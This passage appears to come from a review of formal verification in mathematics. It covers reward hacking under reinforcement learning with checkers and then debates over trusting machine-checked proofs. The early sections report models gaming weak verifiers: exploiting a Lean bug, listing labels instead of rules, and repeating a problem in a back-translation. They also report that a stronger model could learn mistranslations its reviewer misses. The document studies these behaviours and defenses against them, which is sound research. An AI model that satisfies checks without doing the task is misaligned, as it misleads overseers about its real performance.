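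The Lean check also made errors. Of the answers it accepted during training, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to translation, not to Lean. On MATH-500, about 12% of the translations that the checking model approved were unfaithful. The Lean check also missed 12% of right answers, while the judge missed 4%.

At first, a training step took about 100 seconds with labels and 300 with Lean. The extra time shrank as training went on, because the system stored the results of its checks and the model repeated more of its answers.

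### What a weak checker teaches

Reward hacking means earning a reward by satisfying the checker without doing the intended task. Researchers disagree about whether training creates this behavior or only preserves mistakes the model already made. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the question with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

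Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by about 60 percentage points on average and increased in every run. When a wrong answer passes on one problem, it becomes more likely on the others too. Each problem where it fails makes it less likely again, but an answer that passes on every problem has no failures to reduce its likelihood.

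This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that shared errors matter more than frequent ones. It also suggests that the most dangerous faults in a Lean-based reward are those that affect many theorems. A bug that lets unfinished proofs compile could reward them on many theorems, whereas a mistranslated problem rewards a wrong answer to that problem alone.

DeepSeek's provers may be an example of a model learning to exploit a gap in the checker. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters solved 13 PutnamBench problems that its 671-billion-parameter counterpart had not, and describes this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used one unusual technique, which Vamshi and Yang link to the Lean bug behind the false proofs they found in their audit. Some of the 13 proofs may still be valid. The large model was trained with the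 same kind of reward but did not use the technique, so not every model learns to exploit a gap.

Models also satisfy other kinds of checker without solving the problem:

- Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often just listed the right label for each train, which the checker accepted. Models without such training, including GPT-4.5, did not. The two groups differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that RLVR is the cause.
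- *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a reward for Lean statements that still matched the original problem after another model had translated them back into English. Sometimes the back-translation repeated the original word for word, which earned full marks however bad the Lean was.

Rewarding a translator whenever its code compiles would also reward unfaithful translations. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 198 of an agent's statements compiled, but only 131 of those met the standard for faithfulness.

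Training with a weak checker sometimes does little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105 per task. The original tests overstated the model's success during training by 8.4 percentage points. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stricter tests. About 48% of these programs had real bugs, and many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests. But on new tasks, the two versions of the model had success rates only 0.2 points apart. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang warns that larger models or longer training could give different results.

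### Defenses

The simplest defense is to give no reward for known shortcuts. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do. A model gets no reward if it changes the program, adds an assumption or writes a specification that is true of every program. Without the last rule, an empty specification that passes could get more reward than a serious attempt that fails. In similar training, *AuXSpec* (2026) bans `sorry`, extra axioms and compiled evaluation, and ignores tests that never use the model's output.

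Such rules work only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Developers can look for others before training by feeding the checker many unusual inputs, as in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026). Zhang instead took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts predicted well where wrongly rewarded programs would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

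Developers who cannot fix every fault should start with the wrong answers the model already gives on many problems. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of faults led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its setting, even a complete record of training, including the rewards, gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the checker accepted. Someone therefore has to judge a sample of answers by other means. In simple simulated tasks, using these audits to correct the training reduced reward hacking and increased the share of right answers.

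### Models stronger than their reviewers

A model used as a reviewer becomes less useful as the model it reviews gets stronger. Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of known answers needed. Zhang also cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect, in mathematics and other subjects.

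Lean's kernel does not have this weakness. People can therefore train and check a mathematical prover whose arguments they could not follow, provided they can judge the formal statements and the kernel is sound. But in JURY-RL, models also wrote and approved the statements, and most of the errors came from those steps. A stronger model trained against a model reviewer could learn to produce mistranslations that the reviewer misses, and Lean would not detect them.

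## What mathematicians ask for before they accept a machine-checked result

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. The proof is more than 17 million lines of Lean, and the accompanying four-page note does not contain the argument. Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. The next day, the Lean community certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

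Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone had written an explanation for human readers. People arguing about machine-checked proofs often confuse whether a theorem is true with whether its proof has given mathematicians any understanding.

### The case against mass-produced proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read its proof, criticize it, simplify it, teach it and reuse it. Nobody does this with a long mechanical proof that a program is correct, so they argued that such a proof cannot earn the same belief. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's October papers. They object that the formal statement may not match the meaning of the original problem (specification),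 that the checking software itself needs checking (regress), and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct (utility).

Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Peer review of his own proof of the Kepler conjecture stalled with the referees reportedly 99% certain that it was correct, and only a formal proof settled the matter.

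Expert readers also miss errors in shorter proofs. Fukui gives the example of Vladimir Voevodsky, who found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Few people check the technical arguments of an author they trust. But expert reading can work very well when a result gets enough attention, as when a referee's questions exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

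### Whether the statement is right

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the problem of specification with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not excluded such shapes, and mathematicians needed another century to find a definition that excludes them.

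Lean would probably have exposed Euler's mistake about polyhedra, because no proof of his formula would compile with a definition of "polyhedron" that included picture frames. But Lean could have accepted a proof that used too narrow a definition. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions in those theorems will never be settled. However, Lean had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months before they made this prediction.

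This objection is stronger when a problem needs many new definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* measured the Lean code for OpenAI's ten August results. Lean checks the proofs, which are 379 times as large as the statements, so a person has little to read. But the statements introduce 218 definitions, and an expert has to compare each with its standard meaning.

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. A critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample do not meet one of the conjecture's conditions, and a mathematician at OpenAI disagreed. Four weeks later the dispute was still open, and there was no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line Lean statement and explained what it meant. However, the Lean proof is strong evidence that the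 groups do meet the disputed condition. The statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way, so Lean should have accepted the proof only if the groups meet it. A specialist still needs to check the other definitions.

No program can completely take over the job of judging whether a formal statement matches the original question. Checking the match by machine requires a second formal version of the question, and someone then has to check that version.

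For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work in advance, because Alpöge proved a statement that was already in Mathlib. Fukui recounts that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed a problem with an early version of that statement. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean assigns it one anyway, and the early version depended on this arbitrary value. If that value had been 0, the function would have had a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

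### Whether the checker is right

According to DeMillo and Lipton, anyone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. The model does not belong on this list if the question is whether the theorem is true, because the kernel checks the proof, and the translation matters only for the statement. The kernel, compiler and operating system do require trust, as the soundness bugs of 2026 showed.

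An audit can make an undetected failure very unlikely, though it cannot end this regress. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published a log of his checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a doctored copy of the library. Lean's kernel and three other checkers accepted the proof, and one of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes.

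Two of the checkers that the Lean community used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Their compilers and hardware could still be faulty. But for a false proof to be accepted, such a fault would have to cause errors in programs written in different languages, and dozens of people had compiled the code themselves.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything. In Lean, a false lemma can get in only through a bad axiom or a fault in the checking software, and people can recheck the whole library whenever someone finds a bug. A wrong definition is harder to catch because it may not cause a contradiction. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that someone could "hack" mathematics by subtly changing key definitions in Mathlib.

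### Whether an unreadable proof is useful

Even if the statement and the software are perfect, DeMillo and Lipton see no use in knowing that an unreadable proof exists. They value proofs for the techniques and ideas that other people can borrow.

This underrates the value of knowing what is true. For example, a standard test for whether a large number n is prime repeats a calculation with different starting numbers, called bases. Results by Gary Miller and Eric Bach imply that trying every base up to 2(ln n)² always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge also proved the version of that hypothesis they need, so the guarantee is now unconditional. Anyone who uses such a theorem can now rely on its conclusion, even if, as DeMillo and Lipton object, nobody systematically removes the "if" from these theorems.

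Checking a proof does not spread its ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Fukui calls the gap between a verified theorem and an understood one an "understanding debt", because only people who understand a method can apply it to new problems.

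People have already begun trying to make the proof of the Riemann hypothesis easier to understand. Five days after the release, a rewritten proof appeared that was about 150 times shorter. Someone also wrote a 265-page guide, though it relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to produce a readable proof. An earlier AI result took much less time to explain. When OpenAI announced its model's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, five mathematicians published a digested version the same day.

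Formalization can also lead to new ideas. Lee describes a project to formalize a theorem about sets in vector spaces. The theorem's bound contained the exponent 12, which someone later lowered to 11 by changing another constant from 1/9 to 1/8. The existing Lean code apparently made this improvement easy to formalize. The team on a sphere-packing project found a more direct proof of a technical step. But people who knew the arguments led both projects, and they would have learned much less from millions of lines that a model wrote alone. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents now produce formal proofs too large for any one person to check, and that producing them does not by itself give a community mathematics it can trust and reuse.

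DeMillo and Lipton do not want to ban Lean proofs, but they challenge AI developers to send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, to explain one result and answer questions. This would be a good way to test understanding, but a poor way to check whether the result is true. For example, Alpöge might have struggled with such a talk on the day that several checkers accepted his proof.

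### Trusting Lean without following the proof

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, describes mathematical reasoning as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until the argument compels belief. Lean automates the skeptic's part. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

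De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that what is missing are the reasons a proof gives people, which do not depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust each other in practice, but in principle each can check an intelligible proof alone. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's very different definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A Lean proof is much closer to this than a journal article is, so part of the disagreement is about what "proof" means.

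Friedman's position is reasonable, but as an authority, Lean's check deserves more trust than a referee's private judgment, which other people cannot repeat. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check, although doing so does not tell them why the theorem holds.

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a proof written by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable models become. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a different concept from the one people use, such as an operation that matches addition until the numbers become enormous. Its past success is therefore evidence only that its next proof is probably right.

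Tanswell and Berg doubt that checking can solve this. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and a model can make mistakes in places where no competent mathematician would. If a model translates the proof into Lean, it might add assumptions or make the theorem trivial.

Tanswell and Berg quote the best reply to their worry, which comes from the computer scientist Talia Ringer. If people have already stated the theorem formally, the model's unreliability does not matter, because the kernel checks the proof. A step based on a deviant form of addition would fail unless it also followed from the real definition. An audit would reveal extra axioms or a changed theorem. The worry remains serious when a model also writes the statement, or when people use Lean to judge a written proof, as Bastounis and colleagues argued over Navier–Stokes.

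A computer check is still partly empirical evidence, since hardware and software can fail. But this is also true of the proof of the four-color theorem, which mathematicians widely accept, and long proofs by hand depend on people calculating correctly.

### Standards for claimed proofs

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) warned that the Lean community was not ready to judge claimed proofs of important open problems. He asked for clear guidance, a well-tested comparator, and challenge files that import only Mathlib, so that everyone agrees on what a claimant has to prove.

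In the same discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that it is easier to tell whether a Lean statement matches the text for famous conjectures than for an ordinary lemma in a preprint, where the average referee would find it very hard. Joseph Myers added that Mathlib needs more definitions before it can express many open problems. Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supplementary code at the time.

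Eleven months later, the audit of the Riemann proof closely followed Rute's proposals. The community wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. The audit covered the four questions that Xena had published eight days before the release: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

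Public registries run similar mechanical checks on less famous results. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) presents one that uses comparator and lets experts sign off on the statements. In August 2026, Terence Tao announced another, *Palomar*, on his blog What's new, because non-experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a project proves what its author claims. A Palomar template on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has authors provide a small challenge file and details of how they used automation and who reviewed the work. Its placeholder answers are deliberately invalid so that authors cannot leave them in by accident.

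A result can pass these checks before mathematicians accept it. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) describes how a programmer with little mathematical training spent a month getting AI models to prove a 50-year-old conjecture. The conjecture is that if ab = cd in a certain number system that includes infinite whole numbers, both products come from regrouping the same four factors, just as 2, 5, 3 and 7 give both 10 × 21 and 6 × 35. The proof passed Palomar's checks, and a few people who know Lean and the field thought the statement seemed correct. But Abramov stresses that mathematicians have not independently verified the proof.

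*Verification abundance* proposes four levels to show readers how far the checking of a result has gone:

1. The kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The authors have also put the statements in separate files for others to audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that the formal statement matches the informal claim.

OpenAI's ten August results are at level 2. The Riemann proof reaches at least level 3 because experts had already examined Mathlib's statement. *Verification abundance* also asks developers to disclose how many problems they tried and abandoned, what the failures cost, who reviewed each statement, and which definitions do not come from an established library.

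The profession's formal rules cover machine checking in less detail. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines make authors primarily responsible for correctness. The Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 rules for its million-dollar prizes require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. Fukui argues that these rules are out of date for problems with an agreed formal statement. This argument would be convincing if the wait served only to establish correctness, but the wait also gives people time to understand the proof. The Leiden Declaration, which an interdisciplinary group published in June 2026, sets out professional guidelines for AI in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report that many people think AI companies have ignored some of these guidelines, including the call for open science.

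At least one reviewer has asked an author for a formal proof. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The journal returned it without a full review, and the reviewer advised formalizing the argument in Lean with AI agents and publishing the code before submitting the paper anywhere. Fukui did so and found a gap. The paper had assumed that a polynomial never has a square value unless it is the square of another polynomial, but t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial and equals 1, which is a square, when t = 0. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow from the missing claim, so anyone continuing the work can start with that claim instead of reading all 60 pages.
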